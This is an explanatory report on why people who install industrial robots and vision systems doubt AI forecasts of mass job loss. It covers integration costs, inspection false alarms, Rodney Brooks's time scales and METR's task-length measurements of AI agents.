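# Why Automation Practitioners and AI Forecasters Disagree About Job Displacement

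## What the two sides disagree about

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people would otherwise do. Factories have used industrial robots for decades, along with machine vision, the cameras and software that inspect parts or locate them for a robot. Large language models, which reached the wider public with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, are AI systems that learn from text and can draft documents, write code and carry out long sequences of steps on a computer. Some people who build or study these models expect them to take over a large part of paid work within years. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years.

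Many people who install robots and vision systems for a living doubt forecasts of this kind. Their doubt may be valuable evidence, because they know what happens between a working demonstration and a working production line, but it may be worth little if that knowledge applies only to older machines.

### Practitioners, forecasters and economists

In this report, a practitioner is someone who designs, installs, runs or maintains automation at a workplace. Examples are machine-vision engineers, roboticists, machinists and systems integrators, who turn a newly delivered robot into a working production cell. A forecaster is someone who publishes dated or probabilistic predictions about AI and its effects. The term covers forecasting researchers, trained generalists with a record of accurate predictions, economists and the leaders of AI companies.

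Opinions differ within each group. Matt Moschner, chief executive of the machine-vision maker Cognex, told Tech Briefs that AI has made it possible to automate inspection tasks once too variable for anyone to define by hand. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he also knows the trade. Tawil finds three camps among those who write about AI and work. The alarmed, including Amodei, expect AI to substitute for much white-collar labor over roughly the next decade. The patient, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect a gradual change over several decades. The excited, many of them investors, expect AI to create more opportunities for human labor than it eliminates. The patient are mostly academics, but a systems integrator would recognize their reasons, which include brittle systems and slow reorganization.

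Economists often fall between the two sides. They publish predictions, which makes them forecasters by the definition above, but many expect slow uptake, as practitioners do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that the average economist surveyed gave a 61 percent probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. These economists predicted only small declines in the share of adults in the labor force, about what an aging population would produce anyway. A 2026 Brookings analysis found the evidence on AI's effects so far inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature.

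### Tasks, jobs and three kinds of effect

A supermarket cashier scans goods, takes payment, checks the age of people buying alcohol, corrects wrong prices and watches for theft. Each of these is a task, and the job is the whole set of tasks. Forecasts of job loss often fail to distinguish tasks from jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) illustrates the difference with radiologists, who read scans but also check them against patient histories, judge urgency, communicate results and sign reports.

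Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could in principle perform or speed up, whatever the cost. If scanning and payment fill 70 percent of a cashier's shift and a self-checkout kiosk can handle both, the job is 70 percent exposed, measured by time. To define "speed up" precisely, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, ask whether access to a current AI system could cut the time for a task by at least half at equal quality. They had seven AI models answer this for 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could reach the threshold alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software or integration, or the ability to interpret images, and 0 if it could not reach the threshold even with these.

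That weight of one half is a convention, taken from an influential earlier index to make the results comparable. Mouchel and colleagues stress that no data can settle what the weight should be. At one half, the version of their index that they adjusted to match observed AI use counts fewer exposed workers than the earlier index, but it counts more if only unaided speed-ups are included. An arbitrary weight is awkward here because it applies to integration that nobody has built yet, which is exactly what practitioners and forecasters disagree about.

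Exposure figures have other limits. Fortune (2026) counted five competing measures and noted that the theoretical ones run higher than those based on actual use, because they leave out whether anyone is adopting the technology and whether it is worth the cost. Averages can also hide bottlenecks. For example, a kiosk that handles everything except the age check still needs a person nearby. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) cites critics who say that two occupations with the same average exposure may fare quite differently when their tasks depend on one another.

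Displacement is the loss of work by people whose tasks machines take over, not counting any new work created. In Tawil's example, four kiosks and one employee who oversees them replace four cashiers. If one of the cashiers stays on as that employee, the kiosks have displaced three. The example also shows partial automation, in which a machine does part of a task and people do the rest, because the kiosk takes the payment and the employee clears the errors.

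The net employment effect is the change in total employment after accounting for displacement, growth in demand and new tasks. Cheaper checkout might let the chain open more stores, and the kiosks create work for people who build and repair them. Tawil expects such offsets to be weak where demand is more or less fixed. Groceries are probably a fair example, since few households will buy much more food because checkout is cheaper. Writers also use "displacement" in different senses, which causes confusion. *The Capability Ladder* (2026), a paper on training workers for AI, uses it for the net fall in demand for labor after productivity gains. Someone can deny displacement in that sense and still accept that the three cashiers lost their jobs.

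### The chain from capability to employment

A forecast of mass job loss has to pass through six links, whether or not its author spells them out:

1. The system can do the task in a test.
2. It is reliable enough for real use.
3. It costs less than the worker.
4. Firms adopt it.
5. Firms then employ fewer people.
6. Total employment falls.

An AI agent's reliability is separate from its test performance. In his conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, published by AI as Normal Technology in 2026, Narayanan points out that an agent with 70 percent accuracy might succeed every time on 70 percent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30 percent of the time on any task. The benchmarks his team examined give both agents the same score, but an employer can hand the dependable tasks to the first agent and has little use for the second.

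The cost comparison has to include integration cost, which is everything beyond the price of a machine or model that a firm spends to make it work in a particular workplace. This cost can make many uses of automation uneconomical. According to The Robot Report, MIT researchers studying computer vision found that AI could economically replace only about 23 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks at the time. Firms that could save money by automating may still hold back. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a paper that models a rapid spread of AI, attributes the gap between what AI can technically do and what it replaces to integration, verification, quality assurance and liability. A firm that does automate may also keep its staff and produce more, or move people to the remaining tasks.

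Modest disagreements compound quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an economy has 10 million jobs, and a forecaster and a practitioner agree that AI can do 40 percent of the work in a test. The forecaster thinks 80 percent of the remaining work gets through each later link, and the practitioner thinks 50 percent does. The table shows how many jobs' worth of work has made it through each link after ten years.

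| Link | Forecaster | Practitioner |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do the work in a test | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| It is reliable enough for real use | 3,200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| It costs less than the worker | 2,560,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Firms adopt it | 2,050,000 | 500,000 |
| Firms then employ fewer people | 1,640,000 | 250,000 |
| Total employment falls | 1,310,000 | 125,000 |

The forecaster arrives at a 13 percent fall in employment and the practitioner at a little over 1 percent, a tenfold gap, though neither has made an extreme claim. They agree about what AI can do, so arguing about the latest test results would not settle their disagreement.

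The arithmetic is oversimplified, because the links depend on one another. A more reliable system needs less checking, costs less to run and attracts more buyers, so someone who is hopeful about reliability has reason to be hopeful about cost and adoption too. The excited camp expects total employment to rise, which no percentage between 0 and 100 in the bottom row can express. Every figure also needs a date, because a share that looks absurd for 2030 may be reasonable for 2055.

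People also divide the chain into links differently. In the scenarios that Karger and colleagues gave their respondents, a capability counted as "achieved" only if an AI system could do the thing as cheaply and reliably as humans do it today. That definition combines the first three links. A roboticist who hears that robots will be "capable" of washing dishes may picture a demonstration video and object that it proves little, but the scenario already assumes that the robots match humans on cost and reliability. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI and much less about the pace of AI progress. But their expert groups were economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and proven forecasters, so the result does not show where practitioners disagree with the others.

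### Two explanations of the practitioners' doubt

Most practitioners have worked with narrow systems, which are engineered for one task or a small family of tasks. The forecasts mostly concern general-purpose systems, which are models or robots meant to take on many tasks with little or no engineering for each. The main question is whether experience with narrow systems carries over to general-purpose ones. Later sections test both possible answers, then discuss two ways in which the two sides may disagree less than they seem to.

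According to the friction explanation, practitioners are skeptical because of obstacles that general-purpose systems will also face. Deployment friction is anything that delays or prevents the use of a working technology, including integration costs, reliability demands, regulation and reorganization. Narayanan raises a version of this idea when he wonders whether people who have had little success deploying AI know something about its practical limits that the AI industry does not. He uses electricity as a historical example. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which did not work well. The gains came some 40 years later, after they had reorganized the factory, and the way they hired and trained workers, around power that could be sent anywhere.

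According to the extrapolation explanation, practitioners expect future systems to have the difficulties of narrow systems when they will not. An argument in the World Economic Forum's *OK computer* (2019) may fit this explanation. *OK computer* argues that changing products in a factory full of robots can take months, because scarce and expensive roboticists must reprogram every machine, whereas people on the line can switch overnight. It concludes that assembly jobs are safe until robots can think and adapt on their own, which "won’t happen in our lifetimes". The difficulty was real, but it came from having to reprogram the robots, and *OK computer* itself concedes that an adaptable robot would change the answer.

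The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the general case in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks the reply misses why human workers are valuable: nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small part of their job, in each laboratory, with its own way of preparing slides. This resembles the practitioners' argument, but Patel also argues that an AI able to learn on the job as people do would be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee, since it could read the company's files in minutes and copy what other instances had already learned. He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately and adds that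 a truly general AI could do the same.

Byrnes's analogy to immigrants and Narayanan's analogy to electric motors differ on whether firms must reorganize to use AI. An immigrant takes a role that firms already designed for people, and firms know how to train, supervise and dismiss the person in it. With electric motors, firms had to redesign their factories. Patel's argument is strong for an AI that resembles a person enough to fill an existing role. It is much weaker for an AI that is brilliant at some parts of the role and unreliable at others, because firms would then have to redesign the work.

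The explanations lead to different predictions about cost. If friction explains the doubt, the cost of integration at each workplace should fall only slowly as systems become more general, and checking, liability and reorganization should make up most of it. Software agents should face these obstacles too, even though they need no physical installation. If extrapolation explains the doubt, the engineering needed for each additional task should drop steeply, and adoption should speed up first where systems are most general. Practitioners who have worked with general-purpose systems should also be less skeptical than colleagues who have not.

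Slow adoption so far is consistent with both explanations, so it does not settle the disagreement. Patel dismisses the slow-diffusion explanation as "cope" and attributes slow adoption to the models, which he thought still lacked the abilities most jobs require. Both explanations may also be partly right, in which case the two sides disagree about how much of the old cost of automation will disappear. For example, a store that replaces its kiosks with a general-purpose vision system might no longer have to teach the machine each new product, but it might still need an attendant for age checks, a refitted exit and someone accountable for thefts.

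### Different questions, different sectors

The sides may be answering different questions. Amodei's forecast concerns entry-level office work within five years. A machinist who dismisses it may be thinking of making metal parts, and even Tawil's account of the alarmed camp describes construction and food service workers as likely to be safe for the immediate future. Economists also distinguish between kinds of workers. In a 2026 survey of more than 100 economists for the Indeed Hiring Lab, 57 percent expected downward pressure on the wages of college-educated workers over the next year, and 34 percent expected it for workers without a degree. The sides also differ in their time horizons. "Robots will not empty this plant in five years" and "AI will do most of today's work in thirty" can both be true, but people who say one often hear the other as a contradiction.

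The disagreement may also be real, with each side right about a different sector. A practitioner who concludes from assembly lines that automation is always slow could be right about factories and badly wrong about customer support. A forecaster who has watched AI take over much of the coding at a software company could wrongly expect a machine shop to automate just as quickly. Restating the question more carefully would not resolve their disagreement, because each has made a general claim that is false outside the kind of work it is based on.

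## What practitioners' doubts rest on

Practitioners' doubts about forecasts come largely from their experience of getting automation equipment ready to use. An industrial robot arm comes from the manufacturer without a gripper, a program for the task, safety equipment or a connection to the machines around it. It cannot do any job until a systems integrator adds all of these to make a robot cell. An inspection station needs similar work.

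### Installing a cell, step by step

In *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration*, Tola (2024) described the integration process with help from a Danish integrator that had completed more than 400 installations. For *The State of Industrial Robotics*, Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) interviewed senior staff at nine robot makers, research institutes and manufacturers in Germany, France and Italy. In *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026) recorded what went wrong while they installed one inspection cell at a Turkish kitchen-appliance factory.

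A project starts with a visit to the factory. The integrator records how people do the task now, estimates the cost and tests whatever looks hardest, such as whether a gripper can hold the part or a camera can detect the defect. Months can pass between design and installation, and factories change in the meantime. One integrator told Tola about a cell that needed changes because a pole now stood in the robot's path.

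The engineers then decide how each part will reach the robot. A person can pick a part out of a bin, turn it over and hold it with one hand while working on it with the other, but a one-armed robot needs a fixture to hold the part, and often a feeder that delivers every part in the same position. According to *The Real Cost of Robotics*, an article on the trade site Automation.com, most arms also lack force feedback, so they keep pushing when something is in the way unless the buyer pays several thousand dollars more for a sensor. Grippers are also specific to the parts they handle. A maker of consumer products told Sanneman and colleagues that companies often have to redesign a whole cell to handle a new object.

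Systems that use cameras are also sensitive to light. In the Turkish factory, a robot arm moves a camera over cooker hoods to look for defects in the glass and metal. Reflections and shadows from the overhead lamps confused the software, so Ünal and colleagues added and moved lights, fitted an anti-glare lens and retrained the software on new images. They also had to move the camera platform because the arm could not reach some surfaces. Such tuning may not last. The consumer-products maker said a vision system will often break down when a supplier changes something or the light shifts a little.

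Practitioners' doubts also rest on safety requirements. Factories traditionally put a cage around a robot. Collaborative robots can work without one because they limit their speed and force, but other parts of the robot cell can still be dangerous. One electronics manufacturer used collaborative arms almost exclusively and still kept them behind Plexiglass, because the parts they handled had sharp edges. In Europe, the integrator has to certify the whole installation. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of the main international safety standard. The new edition adds limits on how hard a robot may press or strike each of 29 regions of the body, and a method for measuring the contact. Hartmann and colleagues expect longer commissioning and higher engineering costs even for simple cells, but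 they doubt that the market will suffer much, since leading firms already follow many of the new rules.

The cell also has to exchange signals with equipment that may be 15 or 20 years old. One robot maker counted 17 to 20 communication protocols in use across the industry. Tola found a gripper and an arm that supported the same protocol but needed an extra device to work together. In the Turkish factory, two robots sent messages under identical names, and neither ran reliably until the engineers separated them.

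The integrator tests the finished cell at its own site and again at the customer's. The standard can be strict. One carmaker told Sanneman and colleagues that a robot must run roughly 24 hours a day for at least seven years. A cell that works well in a demonstration can still fall short of this. If a line handles a part every 30 seconds, day and night, a cell that fails once in a thousand parts would stop almost three times a day, and someone would have to restart it each time.

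After the handover, the factory has to keep the cell running and adapt it to new products. Even small changes can require the integrator to come back. Two of the manufacturers said that when a line closes, throwing the robots away is often cheaper than setting them up for another line.

### Costs and time to production

Integration usually costs several times as much as the robot, but some sources give a multiple for integration alone and others for the complete system. A large robot maker told Sanneman and colleagues that integration alone costs four to five times as much as the robot. A director at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman, quoted in Inbolt's *What are Integration Costs?*, put the complete system at four to six times the robot's price. Today's Medical Developments cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate of at least three times for the complete system, or four to five if the equipment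 needs a larger overhaul. A paper in the symposium volume *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) puts the robot at a quarter of the total investment. The table converts these figures to a common basis for a $50,000 robot.

| Source | Complete system, as a multiple of the robot's price | Integration cost for a $50,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Today's Medical Developments | 3 to 5 | $100,000 to $200,000 |
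| *Artificial Intelligence* | 4 | $150,000 |
| Inbolt | 4 to 6 | $150,000 to $250,000 |
| Sanneman and colleagues | 5 to 6 | $200,000 to $250,000 |

These are mostly rules of thumb, and some come from companies that sell robots. They agree well enough to support the point that automation can be expensive even when the robot is cheap. But the ratio of integration cost to robot price is a poor way to track progress, because it rises when robots get cheaper. If the price of the robot falls from $50,000 to $25,000 and integration still costs $200,000, the ratio doubles from four to eight, though integration has become no harder.

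The time to production varies even more, from days to months or even years, according to Tola. Suppliers sell ready-made packages for popular applications that can be running within a few days, but manufacturers with custom lines often need a long period of adjustments before everything works. For that reason, the consumer-products maker saw no sense in automating unless it planned to make a large number of items. Small firms seldom plan to make that many, and according to the symposium paper, small and medium-sized companies use 0.6 robots per 1,000 employees, compared with 26.1 in the industries that use robots most.

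### Why accurate inspection still needs people

Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts a day, of which 0.5 percent are defective, and an inspection system judges 99 percent of good parts and 99 percent of defective parts correctly. On an average day it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts | 49.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Good parts | 99.5 | 9,850.5 | 9,950 |
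| Total | 149 | 9,851 | 10,000 |

Two-thirds of the 149 flagged parts are good. The error rate is equally low for good and defective parts, but there are 199 times as many good parts. A factory that does not want to scrap about 100 good parts a day needs someone to recheck the flagged ones.

Engineers can make an inspection system flag fewer parts, but it may then miss more defects. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) notes that too many false alarms slow production and reduce operators' trust in the system, but that software that filters them out aggressively can hide real defects.

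Circuit-board factories have the same problem on a larger scale. Machines photograph the solder joints and send suspect boards to a person, who finds that many of them are fine. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, studied software that would screen out these false alarms. Their paper gives engineers good reasons to doubt a headline accuracy figure. About 99 percent of the cases in their data were false alarms, so a program that always answered "false alarm" would be 99 percent accurate and let every defect through. They aimed instead to spare people at least 40 percent of the false alarms while missing no more than 1 percent of the real defects, which is closer to what a factory wants. Earlier research had mostly reported accuracy, and the four closest studies had published neither data nor code. The data also changed over time, so a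 model tested on last month's boards might do worse on next month's.

But in the same example, people may have little work left. Inspecting all 10,000 parts by hand would take about 14 hours at 5 seconds each, while checking only the 149 flagged parts would take about 75 minutes, even at 30 seconds each. A line can therefore still need people to check parts after most of its inspectors are gone.

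Real installations show a similar pattern. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes a system that looks for scratches and dust on sensors for a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. About 85 percent of the images needed no human inspection. The designers still mixed some normal images into the set inspectors saw, because people who see only flagged images tend to agree with the machine.

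The Turkish system was much less accurate, at about 85 percent, mainly because it misclassified the lit buttons on white hoods as defects, so an operator checks everything it flags. But the station still went from three operators to one, and the time to check each hood fell from 82 seconds to 61. Ünal and colleagues, whose employer helped develop the cell, write that it supports the human worker and does not replace them. That is true of the operator who remains, but the cell displaced the other two unless the factory found them different work.

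### Rodney Brooks on time scales

The roboticist Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has published and scored dated predictions about technology since 2018. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026), he argues that bad forecasts come from confusing four processes that run at different speeds:

- A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration.
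- Hype can build within months. Brooks notes that advertisements for AI agents went from nowhere in mid-2025 to almost every bus in San Francisco a year later.
- Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of deployment at scale.

Once a method works in the laboratory, improvements may arrive every six months, and people wrongly expect adoption to be as fast. Brooks's main example is the self-driving car. He heard a talk about one that drove on a German freeway in 1987, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's robotaxis. In 2026 Waymo had a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

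The durations depend a good deal on when one starts and stops counting. The self-driving car has taken 39 years counting from the talk, but 14 counting from the ride. For software, Brooks counts from the start of the Linux operating system in 1991 to Microsoft's adoption of it in 2012, although a company can give its staff a new AI tool without replacing an operating system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a shorter figure for medicine, a heavily regulated field, where AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs three to five more years for approval, integration and training before wide use. The report adds that experts disagree about whether such gaps will narrow quickly.

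When a reader suggested that the cycles are getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. The warning is fair, but it isn't evidence that the pace has stayed the same. His 50-year time scale also refers to the whole economy. A technology could displace many people in one occupation much sooner, so even someone who accepts all four time scales could expect heavy job losses in, say, customer support.

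### Brooks on why humanoids lack dexterity

Humanoids are robots with roughly human bodies, and companies that build them hope they will do most manual work. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, Brooks calls expecting this within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Humanoids are appealing because they could do existing jobs without changes to the workplace, which would avoid much of the integration work. To do that, they need hands about as capable as a person's. Two of the companies, Figure and Tesla, planned to train their robots on video of people doing manual tasks, but Brooks thinks such video leaves out the most important information.

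His argument begins with the successes of machine learning. Systems for transcribing speech, labelling images and writing text learned from huge amounts of data, but engineers first had to work out how to prepare that data. Speech software, for example, usually cuts a recording into short frames and splits them into frequency bands before learning from it. These techniques grew out of work on telephone networks. Nobody has developed comparable techniques for recording, storing and replaying touch.

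People rely heavily on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes a laboratory demonstration in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she drops and fumbles matches and takes four times as long. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

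The demonstration is weaker evidence than it first appears. The woman did light the match, and she had learned the task with feeling in her fingers, whereas a robot could learn it without any. One reader compared this to language models, which became good at language without the experience of the world that many researchers had thought essential. Brooks told another reader that he objected to training on ordinary video alone, not to using other sensors. His case against that method is strong, but it is much less informative about how fast robots with good touch sensors could improve.

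Brooks also doubts that full-size walking robots are safe. They keep their balance with powerful motors, and a falling robot can strike someone hard with its legs. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy. He advises people to stay three meters away. A reader involved with Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, answered that factories can keep humanoids apart from people, as they do with other robots. That would work, but it requires the guarding that humanoids were supposed to make unnecessary.

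### A machinist's test of language models

In April 2025, Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who once machined prototype parts for rocket engines, reported on a machining task he had given to leading language models since the release of GPT-4 two years earlier. Each model received a picture of a small, slender brass part and had to write a detailed plan for making it on a milling machine and a lathe. He says most machinists in a prototype shop would find the job routine.

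Most of the models could not describe the part. They missed holes and flat surfaces or invented features. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's newest model, identified most of the main features in about a quarter of its attempts, but its plans contained mistakes that a machinist would notice at once. It often proposed clamping the part where a hole had to be drilled later. It also overlooked the risk that such a thin part would bend or vibrate under the cutting tool. An experienced machinist might start with a much thicker bar and cut to the final diameter in one deep pass, so that the remaining metal supports the part, whereas textbooks generally advise several light cuts.

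Karvonen blamed a lack of data. Programmers leave code and a record of every change, but machinists rarely write down what they know, and much of it concerns how metal and tools behave. Practice is also slow and expensive, since a single mistake can wreck a machine. He agreed with the forecasters that AI would probably automate much of office work. But he also agreed with other practitioners that it would probably leave skilled physical jobs mostly untouched for a time, though he could not say how long.

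The test covered only one part, and Karvonen judged the plans himself against his own solution. The results also describe the models of early 2025, and several generations have followed. He saw ways progress could come quickly, such as training in simulated workshops or AI systems that speed up AI research. His explanation may still hold even if newer models score higher, because better vision alone would not give a model the unwritten knowledge of the trade.

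### Which obstacles a general-purpose system would inherit

The obstacles practitioners describe come mainly from the physical world, the narrowness of the system, and the organization around it. The extrapolation explanation fits obstacles that come from narrowness, and the friction explanation fits the rest. Many obstacles have more than one origin, so the sorting below is a matter of judgment.

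| Obstacle | Main origin | What a general-purpose system would still face |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding and holding parts | Narrow system | Some parts need clamping whoever works on them |
| Glare and shadows | Physical world, narrow system | Glare can hide a defect from any camera |
| Few images of defects | Narrow system | The factory still wants proof that it catches rare ones |
| Reach, grip and touch | Physical world | Nearly all of it until the hardware improves |
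| Safety guarding | Physical world, organization | Nearly all of it |
| Links to old controls | Organization | Much of it, though AI may write the connecting software |
| Acceptance tests and uptime | Organization | Nearly all of it |
| False alarms | Narrow system, rarity of defects | Fewer of them as accuracy improves |
| Changeover to a new product | Narrow system | Little, if people can simply show it the new product |

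*A Novel Strategy for Improving Robustness in Computer Vision Manufacturing Defect Detection* (Mezher and Marble, 2023) shows how narrow training data causes problems in practice. A factory has thousands of images of nearly identical good parts and very few of defects, so a model trained on them may learn an accidental shortcut, such as where defects usually appear, and fail when something changes. When Mezher and Marble trained models on images of one type of defect on many objects and materials, the models could find that defect in new settings. A few hundred examples were enough because the models had already learned from a large general collection of images. This result favors the extrapolation explanation, since more varied training removed some of the brittleness that engineers complain about.

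Other evidence suggests that practical obstacles slow automation. The carmaker told Sanneman and colleagues that easy-to-program robots had not yet sped up integration, because the arms were not sturdy enough for its production lines. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of general-purpose models for robots, still lists cost and integration into existing factories among the obstacles.

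The cost multiples do not show how much of the integration cost comes from robots' narrowness, because they combine costs from every kind of obstacle. Suppose integration costs $200,000. If narrowness accounts for four-fifths of that, a fully general robot would cut the cost to $40,000, and many more factories could afford one. If narrowness accounts for only one-fifth, the cost would still be $160,000.

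### What practitioners see and miss

Practitioners know that a new lamp can create reflections, that some pilots never reach a second production line, and that some robots end up as scrap. They are also good at noticing what promotional videos leave out. Brooks, who has visited well over 100 factories, remarked that the homes in Figure's training videos were far tidier than any real one.

Practitioners' experience is mostly with the technology of their own day. One manufacturer told Sanneman and colleagues that neural networks needed large amounts of training data and did not generalize, but that described systems from 2020 or earlier. Integrators probably also see unusually difficult jobs, since customers with common tasks can buy ready-made packages. They may not learn how well their own installations perform, either. A research organization told Tola that some integrators never check whether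 a system they delivered is working as well as it could. Practitioners also learn little from this work about software that an office can start using without an installation.

Some practitioners have a commercial interest in expressing doubt. Baryenbruch (2025), who works for an automation vendor, told the average American manufacturer in *AI Will Fail Manufacturers in 2025* to avoid AI "like the plague" and spend the money on automation and on access to data from its machines. His advice may still be sound, since he estimates that at least half of American manufacturers have no automation. Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over. In a review of his predictions, he contrasts Waymo's cars, which rely on remote staff, with his own robots, which "just work". Commercial interest can also favor optimism,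 as it does for the chief executive of Cognex.

There is little evidence about what practitioners as a group believe. Sanneman and colleagues found their nine organizations by approaching them directly and through academic contacts, warn readers not to treat the frequency of an answer as a sign of its importance, and did not interview line workers. Tola interviewed two integrators and two research organizations. Both studies are good sources on what makes installation hard, but neither measured how many practitioners doubt the forecasts. The interviewers did ask whether robots had changed the number of workers, and report that some companies had already reduced their workforce.

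## How to take a displacement forecast apart

Practitioners reason mostly from installations they have worked on. Forecasters reason from trends in what AI can do, surveys and their own judgment, and few of their forecasts cover every step between a capable system and a lost job. Knowing which steps a forecast covers helps a reader decide whether to accept it.

### Extrapolating METR's time horizons

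The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, and AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and explains its current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. The curve can be written as:

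P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon (the task length at which P is one half), and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose b is 1 and the horizon is a 40-hour work week. The model would then succeed on 80 percent of 10-hour tasks but reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, so the 24-minute figure is only an illustration. Still, it shows why a long horizon may not impress someone whose robot cell has to run for days without a fault.

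In the original paper, the best models had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

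A forecaster extrapolates by extending the line from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour work year, which takes 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would get there around July 2028, or in early 2030 at the older pace of seven months per doubling.

A forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra shows how forecasters add judgment to such a calculation. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress looked faster, she raised her median to 24 hours and gave a 60 percent probability to a horizon between 15 and 40 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March a new model had reached about 12 hours and her forecast already looked too low. She treated the 12 hours as a rough estimate because the 95 percent confidence interval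 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Uncertainty about the horizon has a fairly small effect on such forecasts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human task times, and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 shifts a predicted date by about four months.

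Whether the pace will last matters more, and past doublings may be a poor guide to that. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them, but beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks were harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was easier than it looked, but models have since kept up the pace on longer tasks, where each doubling is harder.

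### From test tasks to paid work

METR's trend covers only the first link in the chain, whether a system can do a task in a test, and a little of the second, reliability. METR denies that an eight-hour horizon would mean AI could automate all jobs. Most of its tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. Few jobs consist of tasks like that. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the analysis to other activities, including self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

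The tests also reveal little about which tasks an employer could safely hand over. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. That puts it between the two agents in Narayanan's example, one dependable on most tasks and the other unpredictable on all of them.

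Models do worse when success is a matter of judgment. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

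In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with data on tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI in their own research. The horizons at 80 percent success were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Staff may sometimes set tasks that nobody could complete, which would make these horizons look too short, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

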